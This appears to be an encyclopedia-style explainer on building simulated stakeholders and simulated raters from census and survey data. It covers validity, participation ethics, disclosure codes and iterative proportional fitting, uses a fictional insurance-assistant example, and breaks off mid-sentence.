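# Simulated stakeholders and simulated raters built from public data

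## What simulated stakeholders and raters are

A simulated stakeholder is a model of a person or group that an AI system affects. A simulated rater is a program that scores the system's responses as that person or group would presumably score them. Evaluation teams build the two together when they want to know what people would think of a system but cannot ask them. They draw on public census tables, opinion surveys, published logs of chatbot conversations, and records of which of two answers people preferred. They use this data to estimate who the affected people are, what they would ask, how they would want the system to behave, and how strongly they would react if it behaved otherwise. Most of the work relies on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, but some of it needs only a table and a formula.

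"Stakeholder" is a broader term than "user". If a benefits office uses an AI assistant to draft its letters, the people who receive them are stakeholders, even though they don't use the assistant themselves.

### Why an evaluation needs people, and why they may be missing

Whether an answer is too long, too blunt or too hedged depends on the reader, so a computer can't check it the way it can check a sum. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about questions of opinion, where no response is correct and even a refusal conveys a view.

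Human participants also matter when a question has a right answer. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios, some with a language model's help and others, the control group, with any source they liked. The models on their own identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem, and the study found that tests with simulated patients did not reveal it either.

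The usual reason to simulate people is cost. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real users for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Each design change also requires another round. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *AlpacaFarm* that simulated feedback on 1,000 outputs cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers would have cost.

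Even a team with money faces other obstacles. A product that has not launched has no users to survey. Some content is harmful to read. To learn how people in a mental health crisis would rate a chatbot's replies, a team would have to show them the bad replies along with the good. Some groups are also hard to reach. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare provider that wanted to know what kept patients from getting care, across different treatments and household resources. The researchers built 900 simulated patients in India instead of recruiting real ones. Another of their partners, a business-services firm, wanted reactions to new contract terms without trying untested wording on its own clients.

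### A worked example

A fictional public agency is preparing an assistant to answer questions about who qualifies for health insurance, what a plan covers and which papers to send. The numbers in this example are also fictional. The agency cannot recruit applicants before launch, and it must choose between two designs that differ only in caution, meaning how readily the assistant hedges, warns and refers the applicant to a human adviser instead of answering outright. On a scale from 0 to 100, design A has a caution of 80 and design B a caution of 40. If asked whether a second job would end someone's coverage, design A would list the circumstances in which it might and give the helpline number, while design B would give the likely answer and one caveat.

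Half of the agency's population is aged 18 to 49 and half is 50 or over. The agency wants to know which design these people would rate higher on average.

### Stakeholder, rater, user and judge

Four kinds of simulation are easy to confuse, partly because the same language model can serve in all of them.

| | Works from | Produces | At the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stakeholder | Public data about a group | A description of a person: group, likely topics, preferences, sensitivities | An applicant of 58 who asks mostly about costs and likes some caution |
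| Simulated rater | A stakeholder and a response | A score | That applicant's rating of an answer from design B |
| Simulated user | A stakeholder and the conversation so far | The next message | That applicant's follow-up question |
| Ordinary language model judge | A response and a general standard of quality | A score on nobody's behalf in particular | A verdict on which answer is better |

A persona is the description of a person that a language model receives when it is asked to answer as that person. The simplest kind, called demographic prompting, lists traits such as age and sex. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Personas can also represent people other than users. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool for student discussions of a university's sustainability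 policy. The tool has a language model write short biographies of people who may have a stake in the policy but are absent from the discussion because they are not undergraduates.

Rating and conversing are separate skills, and a simulator can resemble people in one but differ from them in the other. For this reason, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports separately on generating the user's turns and evaluating the result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one language model the profiles of real participants who had each talked with four AI models. In one condition, the model was only a simulated rater, which read the participant's four transcripts and ranked them. In the other, it was both a simulated user and a simulated rater. It received only the instruction the participant had received, such as to discuss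 something controversial, then held the four conversations itself and ranked them. Its rankings agreed less well with the participant's in this second condition, as one might expect, since it was no longer ranking the conversations the participant had judged.

A simulated rater differs from an ordinary judge in what counts as an error. Most language model judges aim at a pooled, crowd-level preference, as *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) observes, and they err when they choose the worse answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) instead treats the judge "as an estimator of group judgments rather than a rater of quality". A simulated rater of this kind errs when it chooses an answer that the group would not have chosen, even if that answer is better. If older applicants would dislike an accurate reply because it sounds curt, a good simulated rater for that group has to give it a low rating.

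### The four parts of a simulated stakeholder

A simulated stakeholder consists of a group membership, a topic prior, a knob policy and a set of sensitivities.

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone assumes before they have data on the case at hand. For example, a traveller packing for Lisbon in July expects sun on most days because past Julys were sunny, then revises that guess after seeing the forecast. A *topic prior* is the assumed share of each subject among the prompts a group would write.

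A *knob* is an adjustable feature of an assistant's behaviour. The agency's knob is caution. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and the warmth menu offers More, Default and Less.

A *knob policy* is a rule that gives the settings a stakeholder would choose for each topic. For example, someone may want one line on how long to boil an egg and two pages on a dispute with a landlord. The rule usually gives a distribution over settings, since members of a group disagree.

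*Sensitivity* is how much a rating changes when the behaviour moves away from the preferred setting. Two flatmates may both prefer a room at 20 degrees but differ in sensitivity, if one complains at 19 while the other puts on a jumper at 17 and forgets about it.

The parts combine in four steps, which a computer repeats a few thousand times.

1. Draw a person. The agency's program picks the younger or the older group with equal probability and fills in whatever other traits matter. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Plurals*, do this quite literally: their software samples a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and turns that respondent's demographics and political positions into a persona.
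2. Draw a topic from the person's topic prior. The order matters because who people are affects what they ask, a point that *Who's Asking?* (2025) makes about roles in particular.
3. Look up the setting that this person would prefer for this topic.
4. Compute or generate a rating for each design.

To compute a rating, a team writes down a formula. The simplest is

rating = *b* − *s* × |*k* − *p*|

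where *b* is the rating the person would give at the preferred setting, *s* the sensitivity, *k* the design's caution and *p* the preferred caution. Suppose one draw yields an applicant who asks whether the plan will go on paying for a treatment already under way, prefers a caution of 70 on that topic and takes off 0.05 rating points for each point of distance. Design A is 10 points away and costs half a rating point. Design B is 30 away and costs one and a half, so A comes out a full point ahead. Let the same applicant ask what "deductible" means, with a preferred caution of 45, and the order turns round: A now costs 1.75 points and B only 0.25.

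Under this formula, applicants who prefer a caution level above 60, the midpoint between the two designs, rate A higher, and those who prefer a lower level rate B higher. Sensitivity doesn't change which design an applicant rates higher, but it does affect the average ratings. Suppose a third of applicants would rate A three points above B, and the other two thirds would rate B one point above A. Most applicants then prefer B, but A's mean rating is a third of a point higher. A team that guessed preferences well but sensitivities badly could therefore recommend the wrong design.

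Generating a rating means giving a language model the persona and the actual response and asking for a score. The score can reflect things the formula leaves out, such as a confusing sentence or a plain mistake, but nobody can inspect the model's preferences and sensitivities or vary them one at a time. The formula can be inspected, but it accounts only for its own parameters. If design B's directness also made it wrong more often, the formula would leave out those errors unless the team lowered *b* for B. This omission is serious because *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) found that accuracy was the attribute of a response that people valued most.

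### Other names for the same ideas

"Knob policy" is not an established term. The literature has several neighbours for it, and they do not all mean the same thing. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) discusses attribute weights: each user has a personal weighting of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the weighted sum is the response's worth to that user. A positive weight on length implies that longer is always better, which few readers believe. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) works with targets instead. A user's goal is a point on several dimensions of a text, and the error is the absolute distance between that point and what the model wrote. The agency's formula takes this form, with a sensitivity added. (Santurkar and colleagues use "steerability" for something else, namely whether a language model comes closer to a group's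 opinions once the prompt names the group.)

The "taste vector" of Fradkin and colleagues is the closest thing to the whole scheme that has been estimated from real choices. Their data are 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous AI models. In their statistical model, the value a person places on a style feature such as length or tables is the sum of an average taste, a shift that depends on the prompt and a deviation specific to the person. The last two correspond to drawing a topic and drawing a person, and both matter in the statistical model's own predictions. Choosing the best of ten answers for each prompt would beat always using the single best AI model 54% of the time, and also taking the person's tastes into account would beat it 65% of the time. Because the tastes are weights rather than targets, they give the direction and strength of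 a preference but not the point at which a longer answer becomes too long.

### Where the method came from

The practice began in survey research. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues published a study of what they called "silicon samples". They wrote short first-person backstories from the demographic details of real participants in American surveys, gave each one to the language model GPT-3, and compared the model's answers with the participants' own. The idea spread quickly. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists uses in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing.

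Santurkar and colleagues asked in the same year whose opinions language models reflect by default. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, which is a concern for an agency with half its applicants over 50.

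Neither project was about rating AI systems. Dubois and colleagues took that step in AlpacaFarm, also in 2023, by simulating the crowdworkers who compare pairs of AI responses. A single prompt to GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its judgments were too consistent to resemble a crowd's. So they built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and for training data they reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. These annotators represented crowdworkers in general rather than any particular group, so they are closer to the ordinary judge than to the simulated rater.

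A simulated rater combines the persona used in silicon samples with the task used in AlpacaFarm. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) examined this combination, which they call "LLM-as-a-Personalized-Judge", in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* and found it less reliable than earlier work had assumed. More recent proposals tend to use simulated people for preliminary work. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which builds simulated respondents for personality questionnaires, proposes using them for screening, followed by a human pilot and a full human study before anyone draws a substantive conclusion.

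## Deciding whether simulation is an acceptable substitute

Before it builds anything, a team has to settle whether simulated ratings would be accurate enough for its decision, and whether it would be acceptable to leave out the people concerned even if the ratings were perfect. Both answers depend on exactly what the team wants to know.

### Writing down the estimand

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that researchers want to estimate, for a named population. "Which design do applicants prefer?" is too vague to be one. In the earlier example, A had the higher mean rating but B had more supporters, so either could count as preferred. The agency cares about the average, so its estimand is

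*θ* = ½(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + ½(*A*₂ − *B*₂)

where *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the mean ratings that applicants aged 18 to 49 would give the two designs, and *A*₂ and *B*₂ are the mean ratings from applicants aged 50 or over. If *θ* is positive, design A wins.

The formula doesn't settle whether an applicant who asks twenty questions counts once or twenty times, or whether the population includes people who give up halfway through the form. Timing also matters, since someone may welcome a confident answer in January and resent it in March, when the plan does not pay. The agency should also state which range of questions its result covers. Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for new material of the same kind, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

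Which errors matter depends on how the team will use the estimate. Suppose the agency only wants to find faults in its rating form. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes teams that have a language model fill in a questionnaire repeatedly to find ambiguous wording, broken skip patterns and unintended loops. Even quite unrealistic answers can expose a loop, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading.

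To rank two designs, the agency needs the right sign for *θ*. Errors common to both designs cancel, so if simulated applicants rate everything a point too high, the difference between A and B stays the same. But if the language model rates hedged answers higher than real applicants do, the comparison will be biased towards A, the more cautious design.

If the agency instead wants the mean rating of design B among applicants over 50, the simulated raters' bias doesn't cancel out. If they rate one point too generously, the estimate is one point too high. Predicting which design a particular applicant would choose is harder still, because a simulation can get every group average right and do little better than guessing about individuals.

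### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying simulated answers. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. If the match is poor, they rewrite the prompt or retrain the model until the match looks close enough, but this procedure provides no statistical guarantee.

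Using uncorrected simulated responses in place of human ones would be safe under two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from econometric work by Ludwig and others. The model's training data must not contain the scenarios under study, or a good match may only reflect memory. The model's errors must also not bias the estimate, and even small errors can do so if they are correlated with a variable in the analysis. Suppose simulated ratings of design A run 0.3 points too high for older applicants and 0.3 too low for younger ones. If the two groups are the same size, the overall mean is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 0.6. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, predicted labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They point out that a team that could be sure its errors were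 harmless would no longer need the simulation.

The heuristic approach therefore suits exploratory work, in which simulation narrows the options and people decide among those that remain, but it can mislead even there. When researchers repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. In a smaller set of simulated social interactions, such as bargaining over a mug, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it missed were among the smaller ones. A wide gap between designs A and B would thus deserve more trust than a narrow one, though models also tend to exaggerate effects, so a gap that is wide in simulation may be narrow in people.

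The other approach, statistical calibration, can support confirmatory claims, meaning claims that a hypothesis fixed in advance holds for real people. The team collects human answers to some of the same items, measures how far the simulated answers are off, and corrects the full simulated set accordingly. If the human sample represents the population, or the team can reweight it to do so, a bad model makes the correction less useful but doesn't bias the result in large samples. The gains have been modest so far. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 further human decisions would have. A team with enough participants to measure the bias well may be able to use their answers alone.

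The agency has no ratings from applicants before launch, so its result is exploratory. The result can justify trying design A first with a small group, but not announcing that applicants prefer it.

### Three kinds of validity

Exploratory use still calls for some evidence that the simulation preserves what matters. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, sort such evidence into three kinds and match each to a use:

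- Predictive validity means that simulated answers match the real answers of the same individuals. It matters for predicting one person's choice or filling in a missing answer.
- Distributional validity means that the simulated answers as a whole have the right average, spread and shape. It matters for estimating a mean or describing how much people disagree.
- Substantive validity means that the simulated answers preserve the relationships under study, such as which groups are more favourable. The agency's comparison of two designs belongs here.

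The researchers tested the scheme on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI at work, which covered all 27 EU countries. Four language models, chosen partly for their low cost, received the profiles of real respondents and answered the same questions. For comparison, the researchers also trained conventional prediction methods, including a random forest, on other respondents' real answers. The results below are for general attitudes to AI and digital technology, on a scale from 1 to 4, among 10,935 respondents.

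| | Typical error for one person | Error in the mean | Spread, relative to real answers | Correlation with real averages across education groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.98 |

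Claude predicted individuals better than the other language models did, but its answers varied only about half as much as real ones. GPT was worse on individuals and much closer on spread. Grok did worst on individuals and on the mean, yet its averages for the education groups rose and fell almost exactly with the real ones. (With so few groups, a high correlation is fairly easy to achieve, and Grok also made the differences between them more than three times too large.)

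The conflict between predicting individuals and reproducing a crowd has a mathematical cause. If *Y* is an answer and *X* is what the simulation knows about the person, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The total variance in answers is the variance between the averages of different kinds of people plus the variance among people of the same kind. A program minimises its squared error on individuals by predicting the average for people like them, which leaves out the variance among those people. As long as people with the same profile disagree, even a better model can't both minimise this error and reproduce the full variance in answers.

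Accuracy on one question didn't carry over to the next either. All four language models were 0.26 to 0.69 points too negative about concrete workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring and automated dismissal. Even if the agency found that its simulated applicants rated friendliness realistically, it would still have to check their ratings of caution.

### Whether people should have a say

Even an accurate simulation may not be an acceptable substitute for people, because participants do more than supply data. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models, three of them commercial products. The proposals' aims included saving time and money, making data more diverse and protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may overcome the practical obstacles,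 but they object mainly to participants' loss of power. Following the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, they hold that participation should reflect people's interests and give them some control over the outcome. Participants can refuse, withdraw, complain or alert a regulator, but when a language model replaces them, these powers pass to the developer or disappear.

A real applicant might tell the agency that both designs are useless because nobody answers the helpline. A simulated applicant that only scores A and B cannot raise this, and even one that wrote comments could not hold the agency accountable. But how much is lost depends on how much influence the real study would have given participants. Someone who scores chatbot answers for a few cents each has little influence over the product, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise shallow participation that only looks inclusive.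 Replacing that person takes away less than replacing a public consultation would.

The objection is more serious for groups with a long history of exclusion, which some of the 16 proposals would simulate to diversify data. Agnew and colleagues argue that this further devalues those groups' experience. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) adds that there may be no sound data to check such a simulation against, because historical records partly reflect discriminatory policy. For example, if applicants with poor English used to give up before the appeals stage, old records will contain few appeals from them, and applicants simulated from those records will show little interest in appealing. The agency might then cut its material on appeals and cite the simulation as evidence.

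Defenders can reply that without simulation, stakeholders' views would often not be considered at all. A small team without a budget would otherwise rely on its own guesses, and the absent stakeholders in *The Empty Chair* would not have been in the students' discussion anyway. Anthis and colleagues have also not seen anyone in the literature propose replacing people entirely, and they argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that critics tend to attack that idea. However, Rothschild and colleagues report that some vendors already sell "samples" that consist entirely of synthetic responses.

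The argument that simulation is better than asking no one holds only if the team really would not have asked anyone. Rothschild and colleagues point out that online panels are still fairly cheap, and they suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the populations that cost the most to reach. If so, simulation is least reliable for the groups that teams can most easily claim are out of reach.

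Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations that inform policy, which would plausibly include the agency's:

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. They should play no significant role unless the team has calibrated them with data gathered together with the community, checked them against what its members report, and disclosed what variation they miss.
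2. Do not simulate populations without their participation. Members should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. Later they should get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest the interpretation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and affected people need a way to challenge its use.

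The guide *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) similarly advises psychologists to work with members of vulnerable groups on designing prompts, interpreting outputs and deciding where simulation should not be used.

Meeting these conditions takes far fewer people than collecting ratings, so a team that can do the first may not be able to do the second. A dozen applicants could tell the agency that its list of topics omits appeals, while estimating a mean rating to within a tenth of a point would probably take hundreds. Involving the community also gives it a chance to object to the simulation's purpose. Luo and colleagues warn that a simulation of immigrants built to improve social support could also help a government plan deportations. Likewise, an agency that wanted fewer claims could use a model of which answers make applicants give up.

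### Consent and disclosure

The people whose data feed a simulation usually agreed to a different use. Someone who answered an election survey did not agree to have their answers turned into a persona that rates chatbots. The Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) requires researchers to get consent before they use a person's data in a way that differs materially from what that person agreed to. Researchers who reuse data that others collected must take reasonable steps to confirm that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. The code generally does not treat aggregate or anonymised data as personal data, so census totals are less of a problem than a persona copied from one respondent's record, which might identify the respondent.

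Professional rules also cover what researchers may call simulated answers and what they must disclose. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), generated responses do not count as participants, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created with AI. They must explain how they generated the responses, report the number of human responses, and tell readers if a sample mixes human and generated responses. The Insights Association requires its members to disclose the model, its version and the source of the data, and to keep human judgment in the process. ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, has revised the code it shares with the International Chamber of Commerce. The new version covers synthetic personas and puts more emphasis on transparency and human oversight, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces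 major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code*.

Some organisations avoid simulation altogether. Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, said in an interview covered in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne excludes simulated polls from its collection, as it explained in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). The AAPOR task force, whose members include researchers at Pew, the research organisation NORC and the US Census Bureau, is more permissive. It considers generating synthetic responses the riskiest of the core tasks it examined, especially for anything other than clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work, and notes that the field has not agreed when, if ever, such responses can replace human ones.

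These rules don't stop the agency from simulating ratings for its own use, but they are a good guide to wording the result. The agency could write that simulated ratings were higher for design A, name the model and the data used to produce them, and add that no applicants took part. It would be false to write that applicants rated design A higher.

### When to stop and recruit people

| Use | Evidence required | Stop and recruit people when |
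|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a questionnaire | A human check of each reported fault | The questionnaire is ready for real respondents, since a clean simulated run does not prove that people understand it |
| Choosing which of two designs to try first | Agreement with people on the direction of similar comparisons | The gap is small, or its sign depends on a doubtful assumption |
| Estimating a subgroup's mean | Human ratings from that subgroup, used to correct the simulated ones | No such ratings exist, or the group is marginalised and has had no part in the work |
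| Predicting one person's choice | Agreement with individuals' own answers to similar questions | The prediction would affect how the team treats that person |
| Announcing what people prefer | A human sample, alone or combined with simulated ratings | The team has only simulated ratings |
| Making a decision in which people are owed a say | Their participation, however accurate the simulation | Before the team builds the simulation |

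## Building the population from census and survey data

Simulating a stakeholder starts with sampling a person from a population, so a team needs to know how common each kind of person is. The team has to choose the population, combine public datasets that each describe part of it, and turn the resulting traits into personas.

### Choosing the target population

The agency could simulate all adult residents, the people who already use its services, the people likely to use the assistant, or everyone the assistant affects. Many residents will never apply for this insurance. People who use the agency's website can already cope with one, so they may need less help than those who ring the helpline. Predicting the likely users can be circular, because if the agency assumes that older people avoid chatbots and leaves them out, it may choose a design that puts them off. Everyone affected includes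 people who don't use the assistant themselves, such as a man whose daughter types his questions and whose coverage depends on the answers.

The estimand *θ* is an average over applicants, so the agency needs a population of applicants, including those who would not use the assistant on their own.

Published work often leaves this step out. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers that used personas with language models. Of these, 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only three targeted a healthcare population. Just 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and about half named no sociodemographic trait in the main text. Gender appeared in 25 papers, age in 19 and disability in only five. For a health insurance assistant, disability may well affect what people ask and how much caution they want. A trait is worth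 including if it probably changes people's topics, preferences or sensitivities, and if some source records it.

### What the public sources contain

None of the usual sources records both applicants' traits and how they would like a chatbot to behave. The main American sources and one international source each cover part of this information.

| Source | Offers | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Census microdata, such as the American Community Survey's | Individual records with age, education, income, household and health insurance | Opinions and precise locations |
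| General Social Survey (GSS) | US adults' attitudes on a wide range of subjects since 1972 | Enough respondents for small groups |
| American National Election Studies | Political attitudes and votes, with detailed backgrounds | Non-citizens, and much outside politics |
| Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel | Frequent surveys of thousands of US adults, some of them about AI | A common questionnaire, since each wave has its own topic |
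| World Values Survey | Comparable questions about values in dozens of countries | Large national samples and frequent updates |

*Previous Work*, a thesis chapter on building synthetic populations, explains that census offices usually publish two kinds of data. Summary tables give one or two traits for many small areas. Microdata give nearly all the traits of each person, but only for a small sample from a large area. The agency could use the summary tables to find how many people over 50 live in a district, and the microdata to find how age and education are related in the wider region. But *SPEW* (2017), a project to build synthetic populations for the whole world, found that totals for small areas were unavailable for most countries.

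Survey records also have gaps. In the GSS data behind *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), 3,309 respondents answered an average of 36 of 60 questions. The people who answer surveys are also increasingly unusual. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Low, 2025) cites a fall in American telephone response rates from 36% in the late 1990s to under 6%, and evidence that Republicans and independents have become less willing than Democrats to answer election polls. Adjusting a sample for age and education does not correct this partisan imbalance if the Republicans who refuse have the same ages and education as the Democrats who answer.

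### From separate totals to a joint table

Suppose the agency knows that half of its applicants are 50 or over and that 35% of all applicants have a degree. The share who are both 50 or over and graduates could be anything from 0 to 35%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 17.5%, but this assumes that age and education are unrelated. With more traits, assuming they are unrelated produces implausible people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

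To do better, the agency needs a sample in which both traits are known for each person, even if the sample has the wrong proportions. *Iterative proportional fitting* then adjusts the sample until it matches the totals. The table it starts from is called the *seed*. Statisticians often call the method raking and attribute it to W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who published it in 1940.

The agency's seed is a survey of 100 people. Among the younger people, 40 have no degree and 30 have one. Among the older people, 20 have no degree and 10 have one. The survey therefore contains too many younger people (70 instead of 50) and too many graduates (40 instead of 35). The procedure has two steps:

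1. Multiply each age group by whatever factor gives it the right total. The younger group's factor is 50/70, and the older group's is 50/30.
2. The education totals are now 61.9 and 38.1. Multiply everyone without a degree by 65/61.9 and everyone with one by 35/38.1.

The second step slightly spoils the age totals, so the program goes back to the first and repeats both until the totals stop changing.

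| | Younger, no degree | Younger, degree | Older, no degree | Older, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| After scaling by age | 28.6 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After scaling by education | 30.0 | 19.7 | 35.0 | 15.3 |
| After scaling by age again | 30.2 | 19.8 | 34.8 | 15.2 |

Further rounds change the numbers by less than 0.02. The agency now estimates that 15.2% of applicants are older graduates.

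### What the fitting preserves

The procedure changes the totals but keeps the seed's association between age and education, as measured by the *odds ratio*. In the seed, the odds of having a degree are 10/20 among older people and 30/40 among younger people, so the odds ratio is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. In the final table, the odds are 15.2/34.8 and 19.8/30.2, and their ratio is still 0.67.

This is no coincidence. Every step multiplies a whole row or a whole column, so each final cell equals its seed cell times a row factor *r* and a column factor *c*. If the seed's cells are *n*₁₁ and *n*₁₂ for younger people and *n*₂₁ and *n*₂₂ for older people, the final odds ratio is

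(*n*₁₁*r*₁*c*₁ × *n*₂₂*r*₂*c*₂) / (*n*₁₂*r*₁*c*₂ × *n*₂₁*r*₂*c*₁) = *n*₁₁*n*₂₂ / *n*₁₂*n*₂₁

because every factor appears once above the line and once below it. Naszodi (2023), in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, also shows that, of all tables with the required totals, this one is closest to the seed. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over cells of *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the cell's share in the new table and *q* its share in the seed. If the seed is a random sample from the population in question, the result is also the maximum likelihood estimate.

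Preserving the odds ratio helps when the association in the seed is correct. If graduates of every age are twice as likely as other people to answer the survey, the whole degree column doubles, and the fitting corrects this completely. But if only older graduates are twice as likely to answer, the seed's odds ratio is 0.67 instead of the true 0.33, and scaling rows and columns can't correct it. The estimate of 15.2% for the share of older graduates would then be a third higher than the correct 11.4%, even though every published total matches.

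How much harm this does depends on the question. If age and education each shift the gap between designs A and B by a fixed amount, *θ* depends only on the totals, which are right, but the averages for each age group would still be wrong. Suppose graduates rate A two points lower, relative to B, than non-graduates of the same age. The simulation would then understate A's lead among older applicants by 0.15 points and overstate it among younger ones by the same amount. *θ* would also be wrong if being both older and a graduate shifts the gap by more or less than the separate effects of age and education combined.

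The same limitation applies when there is no sample to use as a seed. A program can start from a table of ones instead, but that table has an odds ratio of 1, so the result again assumes that the traits are independent. *GenWorld* (2026), which builds city populations for language model agents, fits age and gender in each census tract from a uniform seed or another positive seed. A uniform seed is fairly harmless for those two traits, which are only weakly related over most of the age range, but it would be a poor choice for age and education.

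Populations with many traits need another method, because a table of every trait combination soon has more cells than the survey has people. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,290 traits and draws each in turn from a distribution that depends on traits already drawn. For example, education depends on age, and English proficiency depends on first language and region. The team added a dependency only where a source reported it directly, so traits whose relationship nobody has published may be unrelated in the simulated population.

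### From a table row to a persona

The fitted table contains fractions of people, and rounding them can bias the totals. According to *Previous Work*, the usual approach is to treat the shares as probabilities and draw from them. Out of 1,000 simulated applicants, about 152 would be older graduates, give or take a dozen. For each one, the program can then pick a real record from the matching cell of the microdata. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) uses a version of this for small municipalities. It weights a regional survey to match each municipality's totals, then draws, for example, 500 elderly residents with replacement, so a respondent with a large weight may appear several times.

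At this point the team has a list of traits that describes who the simulated people are but little about how they think. Degli Esposti (2026) makes this observation about traditional synthetic populations in *Calibrating the Instrument*. The team can give the language model only the traits, as in demographic prompting, and let it fill in the rest implicitly, or it can add detail from another source.

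A real respondent's survey record contains opinions that one person held, so the team doesn't have to guess which opinions go together. The team still has to translate the survey codes into a description. When converting GSS records, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) classified people who reported both a race and Hispanic origin as Hispanic, and counted people who lean towards a party as independents. Either choice could change how a model answers political questions. The team also has to decide what to do about missing answers. MatrAIx leaves a trait blank when the source doesn't support a value, which is safer than having a language model invent one.

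**Generated life stories.** *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the person instead of the traits. Its platform holds 35,000 life stories, which language models wrote in answer to questions from an American oral history project. A model then estimates the narrator's traits from each story, as probabilities. If a narrator has a 0.8 probability of being over 50 and a 0.4 probability of having a degree, the story scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 as a match for a graduate over 50. To build a balanced sample, the program creates a slot for each required person and assigns stories to slots so that the total score is as high as possible. The current interface limits balanced samples to 50 people, but unbalanced ones can be larger.

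The researchers tested the stories on three Pew surveys with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the survey about AI and human enhancement, the distance between simulated and real answers was 0.139 with stories and 0.180 with the better of two trait lists, against a human baseline of 0.081. The improvement was larger on the other two surveys. But the researchers had paired the stories with individual Pew respondents, so these results don't show how well the balanced selection works when no such respondents exist. A model also guesses the narrators' traits, so if it assumes that a narrator who mentions church and a bad hip is old, the "older" sample will consist of people who fit that stereotype. Yu and colleagues say that their system does not replace studies with human participants.

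**Agents that match survey totals.** Wang and colleagues gave up on demographic accuracy altogether. They generated 300 agents with varied values, personalities and habits of thought, adding new ones where the existing agents agreed too much. The agents answered questions from a Pew survey on trust in science, with 4,464 real respondents. A regression then looked for weights *w* such that

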